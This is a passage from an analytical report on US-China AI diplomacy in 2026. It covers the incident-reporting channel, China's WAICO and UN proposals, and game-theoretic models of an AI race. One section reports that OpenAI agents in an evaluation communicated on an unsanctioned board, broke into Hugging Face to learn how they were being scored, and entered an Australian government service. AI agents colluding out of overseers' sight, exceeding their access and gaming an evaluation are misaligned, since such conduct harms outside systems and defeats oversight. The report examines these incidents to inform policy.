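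The governments then held no official AI dialogue until 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the new talks to 7 April of that year, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access so they could strengthen their defences. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included no Chinese institution, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

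Trump and Xi agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described its purpose more narrowly, as a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

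Countries competing to lead in AI can still want to know about each other's accidents. On 8 September, Bessent said America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. He also warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Yet less than two weeks later, at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York, he and his team proposed to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, a system for reporting AI incidents.

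Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Using the trade talks brought AI to the attention of powerful officials but also put it alongside tariffs, which could easily repeat the trouble in Geneva.

### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

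| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House announced that the U.S. and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese government kept calling it AI. The difference in terms probably has no practical effect, since the White House uses its term for all AI.

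The difference over the date matters more. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the next round would be in November. The American wording set only a deadline, which left Washington freer to decide what counted as meeting it.

In its account of the summit, China also said that AI must remain under human control. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the two countries planned a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

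Lonergan compares the dialogue and the channel to Cold War confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other's actions and avoid escalating by accident. They do not limit what either country can build, and this agreement has no enforcement or verification. Neither government explained which incidents would require a warning.

At the summit, the presidents agreed to little of what the Center for American Progress had asked for. They accepted the red phone in principle and set a time for more talks. They did not define what counts as a serious threat, set up a working group on slowing down, promise to publish alignment research or issue a joint statement about losing control of AI.

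On 28 September a Chinese spokesman welcomed further talks with Washington but said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported.

In October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to Chinese state media, suggested a more detailed agenda for the November round in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would first work out what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include and what would happen if a government failed to report. A penalty for not reporting would go well beyond anything in the September texts.

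### Shenzhen and the November round

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also expected them to have a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

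Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including rented ones. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting despite the friction over chips. This is modest evidence for the Brookings view that safety talks can survive a dispute over export controls, although the leaders agreed on so little that the talks had hardly been tested.

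In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but its account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

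Bessent gave a more definite account the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both remarks.

The two rules would differ if, for example, a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets. A rule about any military decision would require a person to take part in choosing each target, while a rule about major actions might require only the general's order. Without an agreed text, Bessent's account is best read as describing an oral understanding. The understanding could still extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to other military uses, which would be progress if Beijing confirmed it.

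The separate November round does not seem to have taken place, at least in public, since no report of it had appeared by early December. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date. A week later, after the presidents had met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month.

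The US government could argue that the Shenzhen meeting itself met its deadline, since Bessent had promised only that the presidents would advance the dialogue there. But the two governments published no reporting threshold, staffing plan or procedure for the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### An exercise: the Hugging Face break-in

The incident channel did not exist in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, so the following discussion of how the channel might have handled the break-in is hypothetical.

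METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside sites, and they paused training while they strengthened their safeguards.

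A warning to Beijing would have had to start with OpenAI, because it was best placed to know what its agents were doing. OpenAI would have told the American government, which would have told the Chinese government, which could then have alerted Chinese companies, though any of these steps could have failed.

OpenAI might not have reported the attack promptly. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, writes that American regulation of AI models is light and that some recent hacking incidents became known only because companies reported them. Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate, and one that expects a lawsuit may well consult its lawyers before it tells the government. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*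 (November 2026).

It is also unclear who in Washington would have sent the warning. The Treasury negotiated the channel, but a cybersecurity agency would probably understand the technical report better. The sender would also have needed a rule for deciding whether to send the warning, and the decision would have depended heavily on which rule they used.

| Possible threshold | Would Washington have warned Beijing? |
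|---|---|
| Damage to systems in the other country | Probably not, unless the attack also affected Chinese systems |
| An intrusion that the other government could mistake for a state attack | Only if the agents had reached sensitive Chinese systems |
| A model breaks into any system outside its developer's control | Yes, as soon as OpenAI confirmed the break-in |
| Any loss of control over a model | Yes, possibly before the agents reached Hugging Face |
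| A "serious incident", with no definition | Officials could have decided either way |

A rule covering any break-in outside the developer's own systems seems most useful. It would give the other country time to check its networks before it suffered damage, without requiring a report every time a model misbehaved in a laboratory. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of another incident, on 19 July, in which five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers. OpenAI should have investigated that, but Beijing would not have needed an urgent call about it.

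The rule would also have covered an incident from the previous month. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, the Chinese government would have had to work out whether an American company had made a mistake or the American government had ordered an attack.

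A warning alone might not settle that question. A government could order a cyberattack and then use the channel to blame a runaway model. Logs of the model's activity would make an honest warning easier to believe, but they might also expose security flaws or company secrets. The governments would need to agree in advance on a small set of evidence to send with each warning, but neither September text mentions one.

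The usual model for the channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which grew out of a 1987 American-Soviet agreement and exchange messages around the clock. They work because each government knows what its own missiles are doing. Private companies control most frontier AI, so Al-Sayed calls the nuclear model pointless without regulation and accountability for AI companies. This is slightly overstated, because a government could still use the channel to deny that it had ordered an attack. But a law requiring American companies to report break-ins within hours would probably do more to make the channel useful than another meeting between the presidents.

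The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the break-in and let the Chinese delegation ask questions. This would give the two sides a real example to work from as they write their definition of a serious incident, though a briefing after the event is no substitute for a warning.

### Small steps and wider agreements

Narrow cooperation between rivals has led to broader progress before. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet specialists worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements, which helped advance arms control. MacCarthy and Schonander think the AI dialogue could grow into a network of specialists from many countries, though they would not give the network a regulatory role.

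Incident reports could have a similar effect. Yuyuan Tantian argues that governments need them to build a record of cases and learn how the risks are changing. Washington and Beijing would also need such a record to negotiate a slowdown, because they would have to agree on which kinds of AI were dangerous enough to limit. Some of the work might begin below the national level. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could start cooperating with China while the federal government moved more slowly.

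The danger is that leaders will treat the channel as proof that they have dealt with the problem. Trump could cite it when he rejects stricter rules, and Xi could cite it as evidence that China is a responsible power. So far, though, the channel has had no wider agreement to replace. Neither government has offered the other a limit on frontier AI, and Trump opposed global regulation before the channel had carried any public warnings.

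The record since 2024 offers only weak evidence that small steps will lead to larger agreements. The governments have moved from one sentence about nuclear weapons to a planned channel and, if Bessent's account is right, a broader understanding about military decisions. But everything they have agreed requires little of either government, and the channel still lacks the reporting rules it needs to work. It is worth building even if no larger agreement follows, because it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. A government that reported an embarrassing accident at one of its own companies would give the other side a much better reason to attempt a larger agreement.

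## China's proposals for global AI governance

Xi's call in Shenzhen to keep AI under human control is part of a larger programme that Beijing has been developing since 2023. Beijing wants governments to set the rules for AI through the United Nations, and countries with advanced AI to help others use it. Unlike the incident channel, which involves two governments, this programme would give every state a say, including the many with no frontier developer.

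### AI for all countries

Xi laid out the principles in 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, highlights two of them. The first is that each state should decide for itself how to use AI. The second is that the world should develop AI as a global public good under the UN, so that poorer countries don't fall further behind. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) states the aim as making AI "an international public good that benefits all".

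Chinese officials use "public good" more loosely than economists do. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), Xi promised about 5,000 training places for developing countries in July 2026, to be run through cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). These places are development aid rather than a public good in the economists' sense, because a place given to one person can't go to another. They are probably worth more to a government without an AI industry than another statement about superintelligence.

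Chatham House describes Beijing's position on superintelligence as resistance to AGI models that train themselves and escape human control. This stated position is closer to MIRI's than to that of most American companies, but Beijing has not offered the limits on training that would prevent such a system.

China's premier, Li Qiang, presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, the same month that Washington published its own plan, *Winning the Race*. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes the Chinese plan as a thirteen-point road map covering safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. The plan names the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI and supports the Global Digital Compact, a plan for digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. The American plan focuses on winning and treats international bodies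 mostly as places to counter Chinese influence. The Chinese plan is better suited to an audience of developing countries, but it is not binding on any country, including China.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At the same conference, Li warned of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported. A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Brazil, South Africa, Malaysia, Ethiopia and Serbia also signed. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)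 records eight more signatures at the end of July, including those of Vietnam, Iran and Georgia. No major Western democracy has joined.

The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it, and China became the first to do so in early November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported 38 founding members by then, so 37 had yet to ratify.

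Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO would deal only with civilian AI. Its tasks would be to:

- match countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them;
- train people and support joint research and open-source software;
- coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards;
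- support the UN's work on governing AI.

None of these tasks would let WAICO inspect a laboratory, stop a training run or penalise a member. Because WAICO is limited to civilian AI, it also cannot address autonomous weapons or nuclear command systems, which are among the dangers that American and Chinese experts most want to discuss. Magliveras thinks WAICO could still adopt binding principles, but without the United States as a member, they would apply to only one of the two countries that matter most in frontier AI.

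A Council of all the members would make decisions, and a Secretariat would carry them out. At least two-thirds of the members must attend for the Council to meet. If they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of them could pass a decision, even against China's wishes. With only three members, two could meet and decide for the whole organisation, which is why Magliveras worries about a launch with so few.

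Members would pay dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. WAICO could also earn revenue from its projects and accept money from companies and individuals, provided the Council approved and the gift didn't distort WAICO's aims. These outside gifts deserve more attention than the voting rules, because a Chinese cloud company could help fund the body that coordinates standards in countries where it hopes to sell. The Council would have to decide whether such a gift distorted WAICO's aims.

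### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for two bodies of its own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI advises the UN and policymakers on the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Magliveras has a low opinion of both because neither can produce binding law and nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty on AI. That is a fair description of their powers, but a trusted scientific panel could help establish what the dangers are, which would be necessary before anyone could agree on the limits in the slowdown plans.

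China has put a lot of work into AI governance through the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI, development and national sovereignty. A group of about eighty countries and UN bodies, chaired by China and Zambia, had proposed it. In May 2026 a Chinese vice-minister told a UN meeting that China was promoting global AI governance within the UN framework (Zhang, 2026, *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI*).

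Yet China's own organisation, WAICO, sits outside the UN and, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, runs alongside the Geneva track. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, did not seem to object. He came to Shanghai for the signing and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Basu expects Beijing to build agreement in WAICO first and then take a common position to the UN. Allied governments often do this, and it is compatible with treating the UN as the main channel, but it would give China early influence over the positions many delegations bring to Geneva.

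The United States has kept its distance from this kind of body. Kratsios rejected centralised control by international bodies a month after the General Assembly set the terms for the panel and the Dialogue, and Trump repeated the objection in Shenzhen. The objection fits these two bodies poorly, since neither can control anything. At a summit in New Delhi in 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan stated a more commercial goal: "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." In *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) distrust Beijing's motives but think Washington is wrong to stay away, because the countries that take part will write the rules without it.

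### A Chinese-led plan with compliance reviews

Some Chinese researchers want much stronger institutions than WAICO. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, dated November 2025 and posted online a year later, comes from a programme of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Academics from Britain and Germany contributed, as did Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the online arms of Chinese state media. Because of these Chinese contributors, the report reflects ideas acceptable in Beijing, though it is not government policy.

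The report proposes a new platform under the UN, with a mandate from the General Assembly and some power to oversee what governments do. International conventions would gradually create obligations for member states. It borrows from several existing systems, including the peer reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in which countries examine one another's reports on their power plants, and the emergency procedures that health authorities use for epidemics.

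Four mechanisms would support the platform:

1. Regular public reviews would assess whether countries and international organisations were keeping their commitments.
2. Companies and research institutes would have to carry out standard risk assessments and share information while they developed models, allocated compute and used data.
3. Mediators and arbitrators would settle disputes between governments, companies, researchers and the public, with binding results.
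4. Countries would recognise one another's safety evaluations and standards.

The second mechanism is the most important for frontier AI because it would apply before a model was finished. The third would provide something Plan A lacks, a way to settle disputes other than an argument between two presidents. The UN panel would also sort risks by severity. Experts would handle routine risks, specialist international bodies would handle those in their own fields, and senior leaders would meet about any that might threaten whole societies.

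The report's weak point is verification. It acknowledges that the world has no effective way to check commitments on AI safety, but it calls for strong reviews without explaining how a reviewer would find an undeclared training run. It also criticises export controls as "technological blockades" and argues that they have failed to stop AI from spreading. This criticism is a complaint on China's behalf, but it is also a disagreement about method with Belfield and Amodei, who would both enforce safety partly by restricting chips.

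Other Chinese researchers think sweeping frameworks are premature. Xiao says they may be "unrealistic" while trust is so low, and would start with exercises in which both countries rehearse an AI failure that looks like an attack. The two countries would also agree on a common vocabulary for risks. These suggestions are close to what the incident channel needs, and both governments could try them without waiting for a UN convention.

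### China's rules at home

Beijing regulates its own AI companies more tightly than its talk of open development might suggest. Under rules from 2023, any generative model offered to the public must reflect "core socialist values", and its developer must enter it in a public registry before launch. Under a technical standard, TC260-003, developers must sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and drop the source if more than 5 percent contain "illegal and negative" information. They must also suspend users who keep trying to get forbidden answers.

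Wong and Fedasiuk conclude that these rules treat safety mainly as regime security, and the details support this. Testing a model for criticism of the Communist Party does not reveal whether it hides its goals. An AI safety benchmark from a government think tank also has a category for "sensitive politics".

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, covers the danger that people will lose control of AI as well as threats to "ideological safety", and recommends technical supervision. But it is guidance, and China's binding rules are strongest on content. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke noted in The Wire China in 2025 that the government had been working on a general AI law since mid-2023 but still did not have one.

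In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Companies would need a licence to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source releases would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

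The draft is hard to reconcile with the idea of AI as a public good, since a government that licenses exports can keep the best models for itself. It would also let Beijing stop a company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, a power that any serious safety policy would need.

### Is the offer sincere?

Sceptics see WAICO as a way for China to gain influence without committing to much. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová describes it as mostly a "container" for projects that China already runs with individual countries. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, expects it to make state control of information look normal. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) traces China's proposals from the 2024 Shanghai Declaration, which promised to develop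 AI, keep it safe and improve social well-being, to the Action Plan and WAICO. A government could sign up to all of these without changing how it treats its AI laboratories.

China's influence over other countries' AI rules could be commercially valuable. Wong and Fedasiuk report that Chinese firms have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. A ministry that buys Chinese data centres and hires Chinese advisers may find it convenient to copy Chinese rules too. American companies would then have to build a censored version of their models for that country or leave the market to competitors whose models already comply.

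This danger is plausible, but developing countries make their own choices. Basu, who is just as critical of Beijing, finds that they take Chinese products and training without accepting the ideology that comes with them. He wrote two months before the signing in Shanghai, when none of them had yet backed WAICO, so he may have underestimated its appeal. Still, governments seem to be accepting offers from both sides. Kazakhstan, a founding member of WAICO, was also among the countries that Washington announced as joining Pax Silica.

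The meaning of "human control" also varies. Chatham House points out that in China it effectively means control by party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. That would not reassure a Chinese dissident. But Tegmark expected Beijing to restrain its own companies because a party that insists on controlling everything has reason to fear a machine it can't control. The party's desire to keep control could therefore lead to the same limit on superintelligence as concern for safety.

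The record of Chinese laboratories counts more heavily against Beijing. Sceptics complain that the companies publish little about how they test their models for danger, and Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Outsiders can download and test many of these models, which makes up for some of the missing documentation, but they can't see what the companies found during training or decided to ignore. If Beijing cared about catastrophic risk as much as its speeches suggest, it could order companies to publish this, as it already orders them to filter their data.

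China would also gain from looser chip controls, and much of the language in its proposals would help it argue for them. WAICO's founding agreement calls for an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing AI, which would be hard to reconcile with American restrictions on selling chips to China. This self-interest is weaker evidence of insincerity than sceptics suppose, because a country can want more chips and also fear losing control of an AI model, just as American companies can want both safety rules and an advantage over DeepSeek.

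On the other side, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that China is taking meaningful steps on safety and wants to cooperate on the risks. In February 2025 Chinese researchers, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, but the international network of those institutes had left out Chinese institutions. The following month the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. China can hardly be blamed for all of the lack of cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led the framework report with Zeng, so he knows the Chinese side well, but he also has some stake in the partnership.

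China's domestic rules show that the state is able to regulate AI companies, and both camps tend to underrate this evidence. The state can already make a company register a model, filter its data and submit to review before launch. Ordering the company to test whether the same model could help someone make biological weapons would require new expertise but hardly any new authority. Beijing therefore can't plausibly claim that it lacks the means to regulate frontier AI, and if it fails to do so, the likely reason is that it has other priorities.

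Chinese scientists, at least, seem to mean what they say. They have agreed on fairly specific statements with Western colleagues in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which included the 2024 meeting in Venice. Bengio and Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, have been leading participants. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed red lines for AI systems. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help people design weapons of mass destruction. The precision of these proposals suggests that the Chinese scientists weren't only trying to flatter their government. But they can't bind it, and neither Beijing nor Washington has turned the red lines into limits on its own companies.

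### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Beijing would show its sincerity more convincingly by giving up money or prestige in a way that makes sense only if it fears advanced AI. More speeches, signatures and summits would be weak evidence, because a cynical government would produce them as readily as a sincere one.

The clearest sign that China's proposals are sincere would be a Chinese regulator holding back a leading model because of its dangerous capabilities rather than its political output. Suppose a Chinese company trained a model that could guide an amateur through making a virus. If officials delayed the release and published the reason, the company would lose customers to its rivals and China would lose some standing, so the decision would be hard to explain as diplomacy. If the company released the model worldwide as soon as it passed political review, sceptics would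 have a very good case for seeing the proposals as diplomacy.

Export licences will provide similar evidence once the final list is in force. Officials worried about misuse would restrict dangerous models even for friendly governments and approve harmless ones, however valuable, while officials mainly worried about competition would withhold profitable techniques that pose no danger. Outsiders may have trouble telling which worry is behind a refusal unless the commerce ministry explains it.

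Beijing's position on chips is a less reliable test of its sincerity. Accepting foreign reviewers in its laboratories while American chip controls stayed in place would be strong evidence that it was sincere. But if it asked for chips in return, it would only be bargaining, which Salib's proposal assumes both countries will do.

WAICO's leadership was still undecided in August. Its first budget will show whether it funds safety testing or only training and trade. If China lost a Council vote and respected the result, that would be even stronger evidence that its members collectively control the organisation.

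## Would either country gain by racing?

If each country considers only its own interests, whether it gains by racing depends on how much winning is worth, how likely a disaster is, and what it expects its rival to do. China's sincerity would matter less if restraint served its interests anyway, and the United States would need less goodwill to slow down if winning were worth little.

### The race as a game

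In a simple model, the United States and China can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. A country gets 10 points for winning, 6 for sharing the technology and 0 for losing, and each loses 20 in a disaster. A country that races alone wins unless there is a disaster. If both race, each wins half the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how the best choice depends on the risk of disaster.

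Suppose the danger is small, so that a lone racer causes a disaster 5 percent of the time and two racers 10 percent. If China holds back, the United States can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 points from racing, compared with 6 from sharing. If China races, the United States can expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 points from racing too, compared with −1 from holding back, since a disaster in China would also hurt Americans. The United States does better by racing whatever China does, and the same reasoning applies to China. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 2.5 points each, although sharing would have given each of them 6.

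| What the countries do | Disaster risk 5% (one racer) or 10% (two) | Disaster risk 20% (one racer) or 25% (two) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one races | 8.5 for the racer, −1 for the other | 4 for the racer, −4 for the other |
| Both race | 2.5 each | −1.25 each |

With the greater danger, a country does better to hold back if its rival does, because it gets 6 instead of 4 from racing. If its rival races, it still does better to race, because it gets −1.25 instead of −4 from holding back. The game has become a stag hunt, in which both countries prefer mutual restraint but neither wants to hold back alone.

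The game changes when a lone racer's chance of causing a disaster reaches about 13 percent. If that chance is *p*, the racer's expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*, which equals 6 when *p* is 4/30. MIRI's researchers cite a 10 percent chance of human extinction, which is close enough to 13 percent that sensible people could disagree about which game the two countries are playing, although it isn't an estimate for a lone racer.

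Disagreement about the risk is dangerous because a race can start even if only one country is optimistic. If Washington accepts the smaller estimate of the risk and Beijing the larger one, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, expecting this, will race too.

Even if both governments believe in the larger risk, each needs some confidence that the other will hold back. A country that holds back gains 2 points if its rival also holds back and loses 2.75 if the rival races. A government that has to choose without knowing what its rival will do should therefore hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 58 percent chance that the rival will too.

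Unlike the players in this game, who choose only once, real governments can watch each other and respond, which makes restraint easier to keep up. The game also leaves out companies, which set much of the pace and compete for a different prize than their countries do. Nobody knows the probabilities. The value of winning is just as uncertain, and disputes about it can matter as much as disputes about the danger. If winning was worth 20 points instead of 10, the switch would come at a 35 percent chance of disaster. If it was worth only 7, the switch would come at about 4 percent, so a 5 percent chance would be enough to make mutual restraint stable.

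### Racing to the precipice

In this game the danger is fixed, but real developers can choose how many precautions to take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model in which each team makes that choice. It has four main ingredients:

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ (mu).
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0, no precautions, and 1, total safety.
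- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- Enmity, from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Skimping on safety gains a team little when µ is large, because skill then mostly decides the race, but when µ is close to zero the teams are nearly equal and abandon all precautions.

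Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. More enmity always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. To the researchers' surprise, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. The table applies their formulas with µ set to 2.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
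|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and know nothing, a team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it adds a 10 percent risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut safety.

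A team that learns it is weak has less to lose. With a capability of 0.5 out of a possible 2, it will win only if its rival is even weaker, so it risks a safety level of 0.25.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader worries about the team just behind. Suppose the leader is 0.25 ahead and enmity is 1. If the leader's safety level is above 0.25, the second team can overtake it by taking fewer precautions and still have some chance of success, which it prefers to letting the leader win. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.25, where the second team could catch up only by abandoning safety. The leader then wins, but with a 75 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

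This result is awkward for Plan A, which would publish nearly all AI research and let everybody see how close the race was. But Armstrong and colleagues model teams with no agreement between them, and they acknowledge that secrecy can make trust, and so agreement, harder to achieve. More information can also reduce the risk when enmity is low. With two teams, an enmity of 0.2 and µ at 0.5, their formulas give a 35 percent chance of disaster if everyone knows everything and 72 percent if each team knows only its own capability. Their result is a good reason to worry about public league tables of AI models in an unrestrained race, but a weak argument against inspections under an agreement meant to stop the teams from cutting safety at all.

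The model also assumes that a team must give up safety to gain speed, but some precautions make a product better. Several companies may also reach the same capability within months of each other, whereas the model assumes that one team wins everything.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions of people who want America to race and try to show that those assumptions count against racing. The argument goes as follows:

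1. Superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. It would have to arrive in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence.
2. Governments understand this and care most about their own survival.
3. A government that was about to lose the race would therefore see its rival's project as a threat to its existence and might attack it.
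4. A system able to defeat any army could also destroy the country that built it, if that country lost control. The sudden leap would leave very little time to learn how to control it.
5. If control held, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own legislature, courts and voters as over foreign armies.
6. Each country should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should race only if it expects the other to.

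Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a country could race without provoking an attack. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the rival isn't racing, so there is nobody to beat. The leader might hide its project, but the large data centres it needs are hard to hide. Or the rival might not attack because it thinks it can win the race, but then the race is too close to leave any time for safety.

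Their first answer is too quick, because a government could decide to race before its rival takes AGI seriously. Aschenbrenner wanted America to hurry partly because he expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise AGI's importance later. China's behaviour also casts some doubt on the second premise, since American companies openly pursue superintelligence and China has not attacked their data centres. Beijing may doubt that superintelligence would be decisive, think it is still far off or expect to catch up. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to military conflict, but the players didn't face the consequences of a real war.

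The argument about spying is more persuasive. If China can steal the research, the American project helps China keep up, and if China can't steal it, China has more reason to attack. Deterrence by sabotage depends on much the same fear of falling behind.

The strongest argument against racing is that a country could lose control of its own AI, because this argument doesn't depend on guessing how Beijing thinks. Anyone who expects AI to overpower every army on Earth must also expect it to defeat most existing safety methods. Racing could also endanger democracy by concentrating power, although a joint US-China project could concentrate it just as badly.

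The sixth step depends heavily on what a country expects its rival to do, as one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if America builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If Washington considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent would reverse the decision.

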